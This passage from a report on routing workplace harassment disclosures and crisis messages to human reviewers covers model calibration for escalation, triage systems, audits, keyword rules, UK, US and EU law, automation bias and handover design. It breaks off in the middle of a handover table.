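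DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They assumed that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. This is the $R/M$ rule again, stated for the chance of being right instead of wrong. The table shows how often each model made the correct choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
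|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Also states the cost of a wrong answer | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allows more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| States the cost and allows more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling the Qwen model the cost barely helped until the model could also reason at length. An employer that uses a model this way should therefore tell it the cost, let it reason at length, and then measure what it does.

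Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model was right at least 98% of the time in every test, including on the film task, which they had kept out of training.

Without the statistic, the model did the same arithmetic with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, it made the correct choice only 48–68% of the time. It could use a known error rate but could not reliably identify when it was likely to be wrong. Incoming complaints don't come with an error rate. An employer could calculate one from closed cases, for example that 4% of unexplained requests for a shift change had turned out to involve harassment, but only if someone had investigated those requests.

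The tests also used costs well below those in a disclosure channel, with a maximum cost ratio of 50 in the training. The models weren't the most capable available. A leading model might judge its own accuracy better, but the differences within each model family give no reason to assume that size alone would improve this.

### Excluding texts or ordering a queue

In the worked example, a score determines which texts go unread. A score can instead set only the order in which people read texts, as in the Department for Work and Pensions' journal tool. If the score misses a disclosure, people still read it, but later. A filter that is too weak to exclude texts may therefore be good enough to order them.

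Suppose 120 messages are waiting for one reader who needs five minutes for each. If the reader takes them in order of arrival, an urgent message waits about five hours on average. If the software moves ten messages to the front and the urgent one is among them, it waits 45 minutes at most. If the software misses it, its average wait grows by about 25 minutes. That delay is small compared with a good chance of saving more than four hours, but it still matters to a person who needed a reply 25 minutes sooner.

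This reasoning assumes the reader gets to the end of the queue. If she goes home after eight hours, 24 messages stay unread until the next day. If new flagged messages then go ahead of them, some may never get an answer. In 2020, according to figures that Swaminathan and colleagues cite, the American suicide prevention line could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. Demand has grown since then. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats to 988, the national crisis line, were 15% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. When a service can't answer everyone, a score used only to order the queue also determines who gets no answer. An organisation can limit this by setting a maximum wait, after which a message goes to the front whatever its score.

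### Crisis-line triage

Crisis services have the longest experience of ordering queues in this way. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. When it launched in 2013, its software moved a conversation to the front if the opening messages contained any of 50 words such as "die". Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the list flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal and missed a message from someone walking towards a bridge. A model trained on counsellors' later risk assessments produced 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate on over 45,000 new conversations. By the time of Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, written after a surge of messages in December 2017, a newer model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. These figures are good evidence that a learned model can beat a short word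 list, but they come from the charity itself and describe software that is now many years old, so they are weak evidence of what any service achieves today.

Cerebral's system, which ran in October 2022, is better documented. A filter looked for 275 words and phrases, and a logistic regression scored the messages that contained any of them. Every ten minutes, the software posted new alerts to the crisis team. Patients sent 102,471 messages that month, of which 0.55% were crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 66%. The median wait for a crisis specialist to review a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of over nine hours before the system was introduced. A few very long waits can raise an average above the median, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Staff still handled unflagged messages as usual.

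The recall figure is less reliable. The researchers counted a message as missed only if ordinary staff noticed the crisis and passed it to the specialists. They assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless, so a disclosure that both the software and the staff overlooked counts as a correct result. The paper also gives two figures for crisis messages that the word filter stopped, 28 in one place and four in another. If 28 is right, overall recall was closer to 93%.

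In an earlier test of the same system, many of the messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, so even those that weren't crises often sounded troubled. The system found 99% of the crises but also flagged 88% of the other messages, so it hardly reduced the number of messages people had to read. A complaints inbox, where most people are upset about something, may resemble this test more than Cerebral's everyday messages about appointments.

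Recent work on crisis lines has largely used past conversations. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, published in May 2026, reports an F1 of 80% for detecting high-risk calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, but half of the 1,057 calls were high-risk, so precision would be lower where such calls are rarer. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, identified features of crisis conversations that ended with a call to the emergency services, including mentions of lethal means or the police. Another feature was that the texter wrote more than the counsellor, which does not depend on how negative the words are. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, say it is unknown how widely crisis lines use AI, and the results of their review are due in winter 2027.

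The most recent result from live use comes from Sona, a wellness chatbot. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read each transcript after the conversation ended and alert a clinician if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. On a separate set of conversations labelled by clinical experts, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only two of 309 without warning signs. This is far better than the older systems achieved, but these figures exclude ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to judge.

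Among 650 users, the chatbot's conversations produced 50 alerts in 30 days, and answers to a standard questionnaire produced another 234. Clinicians first tried to contact people after about 12 minutes on average, but reached only 73 of the 172 involved. The threshold formula assumes that a review catches the disclosure. If a service can help only the 42% it reaches, the threshold rises from 0.17% to 0.39%. Better ways of reaching people may then do more good than a better detector.

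Glasner and colleagues also looked for suicidal thoughts that the system had missed and found none that needed an alert. But they searched only the conversations of people who had already triggered an alert or reported such thoughts in the questionnaire. The search would have missed a user who hid her thoughts from the questionnaire and only hinted at them to the chatbot.

### Random audits of unflagged texts

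To estimate recall, someone has to read texts that the software didn't flag. The organisation draws a random sample of them and has experienced readers look for disclosures without seeing the scores. If the sample of $n$ texts contains $k$ disclosures and there are $U$ unflagged texts in total, the estimated number of missed disclosures is $Uk/n$, and

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{D}{D + Uk/n}$$

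where $D$ is the number of real disclosures among the flagged texts.

Small samples are almost useless for this when disclosures are rare. Suppose the employer in the worked example reads 500 of its 9,457 unflagged comments and finds no disclosures. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using the usual 95% limit of $3/n$ when a sample contains none. That would mean about 57 missed disclosures and a recall of only 44%. To show that the rate is below 0.17%, the employer would need to read about 1,800 comments and find no disclosures. Even if the true rate were 0.05%, a sample that large would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one, and the employer would then have to read more.

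An employer can spread the work out by reviewing 40 unflagged comments a week, which comes to over 2,000 a year. At 10 minutes each, this takes less than one working day a week. If the software or the staff change during the year, results from before and after the change shouldn't be combined into one estimate.

It also helps to sample more heavily where indirect disclosures are most likely. The employer could read every unflagged request for a shift change and one in ten of the remaining comments. Each disclosure found in the second group then counts as ten in the estimate, because only a tenth of those comments were read. Every text must still have some chance of selection, or the audit will miss disclosures in the kinds of text its designer didn't think to check.

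Readers in an audit can miss cases they don't recognise. Two experienced people may both read the car park complaint as only a request for a clearer rota. For a few texts in each audit, someone could ask the writer a neutral question, such as whether anything else lies behind the request. This is impossible when the comments are anonymous, and the estimate of recall will then probably be too high.

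## Escalation by rule, by request and by law

An organisation can also escalate texts without scoring them. A person might read everything that arrives in a complaints channel, everything in a named category such as violence or retaliation, and every message whose writer asks for a person. These triggers are easier for staff to understand than a probability, and they stay the same when a supplier replaces its model.

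The simplest rule is to read every complaint. In the previous section's worked example, disclosures were common enough among complaints that this worked better than filtering them. But people who don't call their experience harassment have little reason to use a complaints form. The woman in the car park complaint would probably write to whoever draws up the rota, so that person also needs a way to pass her message on. A low number of complaints also doesn't prove that all is well. Morning Star's *Employers urged to do more to combat harassment at work* reports a warning from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) that low reporting may mean employees feel unable to report.

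A category trigger works only if a person or program recognises the category. Retaliation is especially hard to recognise because people often don't use the word. An employer could instead define the category by events, for example by including anyone who complained in the past year and then got worse shifts, pay or ratings. A program can check this against personnel records without interpreting any text.

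A writer's request to deal with a human is the escalation trigger that needs the least interpretation. The system should grant the request the first time, without requiring a reason, and should never send her to the person she is complaining about. This trigger doesn't help people who don't ask, so it can't be the only one.

### What a keyword rule catches

Suppose a program escalates any text that contains "harass", "assault", "kill" or "rapist", even inside a longer word.

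| Invented text | Match | What a reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| My manager put his hand up my skirt in the stockroom on Thursday. | None | Contact her today |
| He's started walking me to my car after late shifts. | None | Ask her about it |
| The harassment training was really useful. | "harass" | Nothing |
| I need Friday morning off to see my therapist. | "rapist" | Approve the leave |
| This spreadsheet is killing me. | "kill" | Fix the spreadsheet |

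The rule escalates the three harmless texts and misses the two that need a person's attention. Matching only whole words would stop it from escalating the text that mentions a therapist, but "harass" would then no longer match "harassed". Adding "skirt" to the keywords would catch the stockroom comment, but also any complaint about the uniform that mentions a skirt.

Keyword lists are still cheap to run, and they give the same result every time. They are useful for flagging additional texts for human review, but a poor way to decide which texts can skip it.

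### A written rule and its exceptions

A language model can apply a rule that depends on what a message means rather than how it is worded. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested this on customer-support conversations. Under its rule, a chatbot should connect a customer to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. Rephrasing the request counts, and so does complaining that it is still unresolved. A message doesn't count if it adds a new requirement, a new question or information that changes the situation.

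Mazza and Levi, who work for Plurai, had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, turn the written rule into a small program. The program asked a cheaper model narrow questions and combined the answers with ordinary code. One version asked whether the customer had raised the same request three times, and whether the chatbot's last reply connected the customer to a person. The chatbot had acted correctly if the two answers matched. The strong model also invented conversations in which the program might depart from the rule, and revised the program when it did.

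They then tested the programs on 286 conversations. The chatbot had acted correctly in about half of them, so guessing would be right about half the time. AFlow is a competing method that also builds programs.

| Model | Whole rule in a plain prompt | SCOPE program | AFlow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

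The smallest model was barely better than guessing when it had to apply the whole rule at once. But GPT-5.5, a stronger model that reasoned at length, reached 89% without a program, so an organisation that can afford such a model may not need to break up its rules. A program is cheaper to run, and it shows which condition produced the result, so if a disclosure was not escalated, staff could check which question the model got wrong.

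The exceptions caused some of the trouble. In one conversation, a customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. He then reports that the tracking page says someone at his address signed for it, and asks again. In a third message, he says nobody there has it and he still wants his money. An early version of the program counted three requests. Under the official reading there were only two, because the second message changed the problem from a late parcel to a disputed delivery. Many people would think this customer should be transferred to a person anyway. An organisation that writes such an exception needs to give examples that settle cases like this before it blames the software for misapplying it.

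Three requests would be far too many to require for a disclosure, and the woman in the car park complaint sent only one message. Under a more suitable rule, the program might escalate a message if the writer describes how another person behaves towards her, wants a change that would keep them apart, and has no adviser already handling the matter. This rule would send the car park complaint to a person, but it would also escalate a request to move desks because a colleague hums. New threats would need to be escalated even if an adviser were already handling the case. Mazza and Levi tested nothing like this, so an employer would have to try it on closed cases first.

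### Software that interviews people who report harassment

Some developers want software to interview the person making a complaint, ask follow-up questions and write up the account, not just pass the complaint on. Constangy's *Harassment interviews conducted by AI?*, an employment lawyer's blog post that seems to date from November 2018, ridicules the idea. In its imaginary interview, an employee reports that her boss pawed her and told her to "play ball". The chatbot asks what species of animal was involved and whether she wants to join the company softball team, then reports her to the personnel department when she swears at it.

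A current model is unlikely to make these mistakes. The lawyer's serious objections are that people can make eye contact, show empathy, follow the conversation where it leads and judge credibility. The last objection is weaker than it sounds. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review of lie-detection experiments, found that people correctly distinguished truth from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whoever conducts the interview, an investigator can judge an account better by checking it against the rota, the messages and the witnesses.

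A better objection is that chatbots may follow a conversation poorly. Those that Amelung and colleagues studied rarely asked the right questions at the right time, although newer models may do better. Leading questions are a further risk, because one in a chatbot's instructions can spoil every case in the organisation, whereas a human interviewer who asks them can spoil only her own.

The argument for such software is that it is available at night and people may fear its judgement less. The evidence for this comes mostly from mental health. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. Eleven valued speaking without being judged. One had held information back from his therapist but felt freer to share it with ChatGPT, and another found sexual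 anxiety easier to raise with Copilot than with a doctor. Eleven valued immediate access, including a woman who had faced a wait of about four months for professional help. Some also liked typing at their own pace.

These people chose a chatbot that had no connection with their employer. Someone who trusts ChatGPT with an embarrassing thought may not trust a chatbot that sends the transcript to the personnel department. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people report more harassment, or report it more accurately, to software than to a person. A cautious employer could offer a chatbot as an optional way to write a first account at any hour, with a person available throughout and a human interview before anyone reaches a conclusion.

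### When people with mental health conditions want a person

In the same interviews, nine of the 20 participants wanted a person rather than a chatbot in a crisis or after severe trauma. A woman who used ChatGPT for everyday struggles said that if she were suicidal she would need "immediate help and support from a human". Seven thought chatbots were unsuited to socially or emotionally complicated situations. Eight missed the depth of a continuing relationship, and one of them said a therapist can return to a subject when the time is right.

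Harassment at work often involves all of this, so a person may find it easier to tell a chatbot what happened and still need a human to decide what to do about it.

The participants wanted clear routes to human help and opposed a ban on using chatbots for support. One said ChatGPT's advice to call her doctor because she was feeling really low had been very helpful. Another thought guidelines were necessary because someone who is suicidal may lack the insight to accept that they need help, which is a good reason not to rely on users' requests alone.

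The sample is limited because all the participants already used chatbots, and Purohit and Heuer excluded people with conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Many of the answers about crises were hypothetical, and people who say when calm that they would phone a doctor may not manage it during a crisis.

### Escalating against the writer's wishes

The woman in the car park complaint asked for a clearer rota. If her message leads to an investigation, the man may learn that she wrote it, and her colleagues may decide never to mention such things in writing. If nobody acts, he may start walking the next new employee to her car.

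Much of this conflict disappears if escalation means only that a confidential adviser contacts her. She wrote to her employer, so a private question from someone trained to ask it is a small intrusion. Opening an investigation in her name is a much larger one, and she should normally have a say in whether that happens. The decision is hard when she says no and other people are still in danger.

American universities have gone further than most employers in taking this choice away. *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (Holland, Cortina and Freyd, 2018) examined the policies of 150 American universities. Most required all or nearly all employees to report any sexual assault that a student told them about, whatever the student wanted. The paper found little evidence for the benefits that supporters of these policies assume.

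The effect of mandatory reporting depends on how many people it deters, which no organisation can easily count. Suppose 100 employees would confide in an adviser who acts only with their consent, and 30 of them would agree to an investigation. If the adviser had to report everything and half of the 100 kept quiet as a result, the employer would learn of 50 cases instead of 30. But the other 50 people would get no help, and the main witness in some of the investigations would be unwilling. If the policy deterred 80 people, the employer would learn of only 20 cases.

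Employers can sometimes act on a complaint without revealing who made it. Lewis Silkin's *EHRC Issues Updated Guidance On New Harassment Laws* (2026) reports that the guidance encourages employers to look for patterns in informal complaints while respecting, where appropriate, people's wishes not to take things further. Withers' *EHRC Updates Guidance On Harassment In The UK* (2026) lists measures against harassment by customers and other outsiders, including less lone working and better lighting and security in car parks. An employer could improve the car park for everyone on late shifts without mentioning the complaint. That wouldn't stop a colleague determined to harass the woman who complained, so it can't replace a conversation with her.

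Whatever the escalation policy is, people should know it before they write. If a form says answers are confidential and someone's answer then triggers a compulsory report, that person will probably not answer honestly again.

### Information escrows

An information escrow lets someone record an account now and release it only if a condition is met. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed escrows for harassment allegations in *Information Escrows* (2012). An employee writes down what happened, names the person responsible and deposits the account with a third party. If a second employee deposits an account that names the same person, the third party releases both. Neither employee has to be the first to come forward, and the dates on the accounts make it harder to claim later that one copied the other. In principle the writer could choose other conditions for release, such as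 a date or her own departure from the firm.

This would suit someone who thinks "it may just be me". But an escrow that waits for a match never releases the account of a man's only victim, and it works badly if few people use it. If a man harasses $n$ people and each independently uses the escrow with probability $u$, the chance of at least two deposits is

$$1 - (1-u)^n - nu(1-u)^{n-1}$$

If five victims each have a 20% chance of using the escrow, the chance that at least two use it is only 26%. It rises to 81% if each has a 50% chance. If each of the five instead had a 10% chance of complaining openly, the employer would hear from at least one of them 41% of the time. An escrow therefore helps if it attracts people who would otherwise have stayed silent, but it can do harm if it attracts people who would have complained openly.

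Software could help match "Rob from lates" with "Robert Hale", but a wrong match would release two accounts that their writers wanted to keep private, so a person should check each match before release. An outside body should hold the deposits, because if managers could read them, employees would have less reason to trust the escrow, and the employer might have a legal duty to act on their contents.

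### When a US employer has to act

In the United States, that duty depends partly on what the employer knows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has a regulation on sexual harassment between colleagues (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009; FindLaw). An employer is responsible if it, its agents or its supervisors knew or should have known about the harassment, unless it can prove that it dealt with the matter promptly and properly. A similar rule covers harassment by customers and other outsiders, and takes into account how much control the employer has over them.

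The regulation doesn't mention software. The employer knows about the stockroom comment if a supervisor reads it. If a program flags the comment and nobody opens it, a lawyer could argue that the employer should have known, since it had bought a tool to find such comments. Ignoring the comments is also risky, because "should have known" can cover an employer that didn't look.

The rules are stricter when the harasser is a supervisor. If the supervisor dismisses or demotes the victim as part of the harassment, the employer is liable. Otherwise, according to L&E Global's *USA*, the employer can defend itself by showing that it acted reasonably to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure or avoid harm in another way. An employer would struggle to make that argument if the employee had complained and its software had filed the message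 under "rota".

The 2024 EEOC guidance that L&E Global summarised no longer applies, but the defence survives because it comes from two 1998 Supreme Court decisions. The commission rescinded the guidance by two votes to one on 22 January 2026. In its announcement, the EEOC (2026) said that federal laws on harassment and retaliation, and the Supreme Court's precedents, remain in force. A federal court had already struck down key sections on sexual orientation and gender identity, according to Boyle (2026), but the commission withdrew the entire document. Its former chair, Charlotte Burrows, told NPR's Hsu (2026) that employers would be left guessing where the government stands. The basic test of what an employer knew or should have known is unchanged.

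### When a British employer has to act

British law puts less weight on whether an employer knew about harassment. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for harassment its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it didn't know, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. An employer can't defend itself just by showing that its software missed a complaint.

A separate duty to prevent sexual harassment became stricter on 30 October 2026. Employers must now take "all reasonable steps" instead of just "reasonable steps", as the EHRC (2026) announced. Since the same date, they can also be liable for harassment by customers, clients and other third parties. The preventive duty covers only sexual harassment, but third-party liability covers every form of unlawful harassment, according to VWV's *EHRC Updates Its Harassment Guidance To Reflect Extended Legal Duties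 On Employers* (2026). If the man in the car park is a security guard from an outside firm, the employer may therefore be liable for his conduct too.

Employers must act before anyone complains and keep reviewing what they do. The EHRC considers an employer unlikely to comply without a risk assessment, and it encourages employers to keep central registers of complaints and run anonymous staff surveys. An employment tribunal decides which steps were reasonable, and an employer that ran such a survey but left the comments unread would find it hard to argue that it had taken all of them.

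Law firms disagree about the status of this guidance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Employers Should Review Updated EHRC Technical Guidance On Harassment* (2026) states that tribunals must take it into account. Lewis Silkin describes it as not legally binding but likely to be a key source for tribunals. Employers have good reason to follow it on either view.

British workers who disclose sexual harassment also have whistleblower protection if their employer dismisses them or treats them badly on or after 6 April 2026. The conciliation service Acas says this applies even if the harassment or the disclosure happened earlier. A comment on a survey or performance form might qualify as a disclosure, which is another reason to check whether people's ratings fall after they make such comments.

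### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

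If software closes a grievance and nobody reads it, the employee has a good argument that Article 22 applies. It probably doesn't apply if people still read every grievance and software only changes the order. A manager who nearly always follows the score is a less clear case. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a complaint score. How carefully the manager reviews each complaint therefore matters legally as well as practically.

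The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules permit more automated decisions but keep the right to human intervention.

Complaints often contain details about health or sex life, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya, writing for SHRM, advise employers not to process such data with AI in an investigation unless they can show this is strictly necessary. They add that employees have a general right to know when AI informs an investigation. This makes scanning everyone's emails harder to justify than scanning a complaints inbox.

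### Emotion recognition and the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5, which contains the ban, doesn't specify the type of data, but Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission used that definition to interpret the ban and gave sentiment analysis of written text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover.

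The ban therefore probably allows software that labels a typed complaint "angry", but not software that infers anger from a caller's tone of voice on a complaints line. The Commission considers the way a person types biometric, so a form that analysed her typing rhythm for stress would fall under the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly.

Text analysis can still be "high-risk" under the Act if it is meant for decisions about promotion, dismissal or working conditions, or if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. A tool that rates performance reviews would almost certainly qualify. A complaints scanner is a less clear case, but one that builds a record of flagged messages for each employee looks very much like monitoring. Employers that use high-risk systems will have to keep logs, inform workers beforehand and assign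 competent people to oversee the systems. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

### Emotional data on work platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who work through digital platforms. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations. The ban can cover text because it isn't limited to biometric data. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

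A platform that scored its couriers' messages for frustration to decide who gets work would clearly break this rule. It is less clear whether a platform would break it by scanning complaints for signs of distress so that a person can help. That depends partly on whether the scanner counts as a monitoring system, which the directive defines by its use in supervising or evaluating work. A platform could avoid much of the problem by having people read every complaint and by escalating on reported events, such as an assault by a customer, without estimating how the courier feels.

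## What happens after a person takes over

A rule that sends a complaint to a person doesn't ensure that the person will read it carefully or act on it. The largest experiment on how well people recover from a machine's mistakes comes from online shopping.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran on its Chinese shopping site Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024. One of the five researchers works for Alibaba.

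Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. The 345 in the control group answered all their chats themselves. The other 302 answered most of their chats and supervised an AI system, built on a large language model, that handled routine ones. They could take over a chat from the AI at any time. Software also passed them a chat if the request was beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation) or if the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). The data cover 680,676 chats, of which about 6% were routine enough for the AI.

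Access to the AI was assigned to workers at random, so the overall results are good evidence of its effect. Customers' ratings of the routine chats fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Ratings of the other chats, which people still handled alone, rose by 0.09. Workers switched away from those chats less often, so the AI probably freed up some of their attention.

The researchers sorted 11,069 of the AI's chats by type of escalation and matched each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from their matches. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

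| Who took over, and why | Matched pairs | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, after a technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker, after an emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6 points | −0.928 |
| A worker, on their own initiative | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| Nobody | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

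Chats ran about 50% longer after emotional escalations. The paper reports 40.8%, but that figure is a coefficient from a model of the logarithm of duration, so the actual increase is $e^{0.408} - 1$. The other durations in the table are converted in the same way. The fall of 3.2 points in repeat contacts is only weakly significant.

People repaired the AI's technical failures, but this took some extra time. After emotional escalations, ratings were about as low as when nobody took over.

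### Why timing may matter

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already frustrated, while the other takeovers came earlier. Workers also seemed to make less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical ones, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with about 57%. Their messages showed about as much empathy as usual. The researchers suggest that workers thought these chats could not be saved and stopped trying.

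That is plausible, but a difference of one message is small. The researchers also treat workers' smaller share of the conversation as a sign of lower effort, although anyone who takes over late will have a smaller share regardless of effort. Pay may also have mattered. Alibaba paid workers per routine chat, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to other chats, so they had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer.

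A more basic problem is that the experiment randomly assigned the AI to workers, but chance didn't determine which chats escalated or why. Suppose two customers each open with a calm question about a payment. The first gets angry six messages later, and the software escalates her chat. The researchers match her chat with the second customer's partly because his first message was equally calm, but he may have stayed calm to the end. Some of the 0.928 therefore reflects the difference between customers who get angry and customers who don't, and the experiment can't separate this from the harm done by the AI or by a late takeover.

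Similarly, workers who stepped in on their own initiative may have picked the chats that looked easiest to rescue. The company's data don't show whether those chats had technical or emotional problems. Few customers left ratings, so the rating estimates for emotional and worker-initiated takeovers are based on 446 and 418 chats. The gap of about 0.4 points between them could be due to chance, but the gap in repeat contacts is too large for that to be likely.

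### From refunds to harassment

Harassment complaints differ from refund requests, so these findings may only partly apply to them. The customers were often angry at the service itself, and a worker could sometimes satisfy them by finding the missing money. A woman who reports a colleague is upset about something no reply can undo. She may also be polite. Neither of Alibaba's monitoring programs would probably escalate the car park complaint, because the woman isn't frustrated with the software and it can handle her request about the rota.

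A rating is also a poor measure of success here, because she might give a quick, friendly answer about the rota five out of five and still have to walk to her car with the man that night.

The harm from waiting probably does carry over. If a chatbot asks an employee to rephrase her complaint three times before it finds her a person, the adviser has to deal with both the original problem and her belief that nobody is listening. An employer could test this by randomly varying when the chatbot offers a person, for example after the first sign of a disclosure or after the third.

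### Accepting what the software says

A person who takes over may also accept the software's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI's work, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of the task. A literal summary of a complaint is more like this last kind of error, since "requests morning shifts" looks fine to anyone who doesn't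 know what a disclosure can sound like.

Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer, but missed errors matter more in a complaints inbox. If an adviser can accept the label "rota" with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it to "possible disclosure", some advisers will accept it. Accepting and changing a label should take the same effort, and any explanation can come later.

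A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. The researchers measured these attitudes but didn't change them, so the result doesn't show that an employer can improve its reviewers by telling them to be sceptical.

A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. This is a reason to give escalated complaints to trained advisers instead of whoever is free.

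Experts still let errors through. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. A digest by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 dealt with errors inadequately. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. A doctor's approval is therefore weak evidence that a draft is right, though the study doesn't show that the drafts made care worse, since doctors also make mistakes in replies they write themselves.

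People can also trust the AI too little. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, comments from doctors suggested that some ignored the AI summaries entirely after noticing minor inaccuracies. An adviser who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag too.

### The original before the summary

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the law names no other psychological bias. Awareness may not be enough, because people can't always tell when a machine has influenced them.

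In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI summaries of Amazon reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States whether they would buy a camera, a dog leash and two other products for a friend. For each product, everyone read an AI summary and four customer reviews, with the summary randomly placed before or after the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries so that some praised a product and others criticised the same features.

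People who read the summary first moved about 0.89 points towards its view on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.39 points for those who had already read the reviews. The reviews had much the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary, and when the two conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. Participants underestimated the summaries, which influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases but which they ranked as more helpful in fewer than 16%.

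Product reviews differ greatly from complaints, and real summaries rarely reverse what the source says. But the experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it showed everyone the reviews, so they could correct a first impression. A manager who reads the one-line summary of the car park complaint may never open the message. If he does, nothing in it will contradict the summary, so he may skim the sentence about the walks.

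An adviser should therefore read a short complaint in full before she sees a label, score or summary. The car park complaint takes under a minute to read. For a file of 300 pages, she could read the complainant's own statement first, write down what worries her, and then use the summary to look for things she missed. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, clinicians saw a benefit in software that prompted them about missed risk assessments, but worried that its summaries would sway their reasoning. Reading the summary second keeps much of the benefit and makes the summary less likely to sway her.

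Conclusions can influence a reader in the same way. Jacqueline Schafer, whose company sells software for investigations, told SHRM Labs that AI shouldn't be the first to assess who is credible, because its suggestion may sway the investigator. Her product highlights the judgements a person must make and leaves them open. She has a commercial interest in this design, but the design fits the experimental evidence.

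Writing down a first view also lets an employer measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong answer from the machine. An employer could apply the same measure to closed complaints.

### What to hand over

When an AI system hands a case to a person, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that it pass on the original request word for word, what it has tried, why it stopped, and any suggestions, clearly labelled as such. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds that the system should tell the user that it is handing over the case and why. Both recommendations are untested design advice for software in general. A complaint also needs limits on who can read it, a deadline, and someone with the power to act on it.

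For the car park complaint, a good handover might look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Original text | Her whole message, at the top, with any earlier ones |
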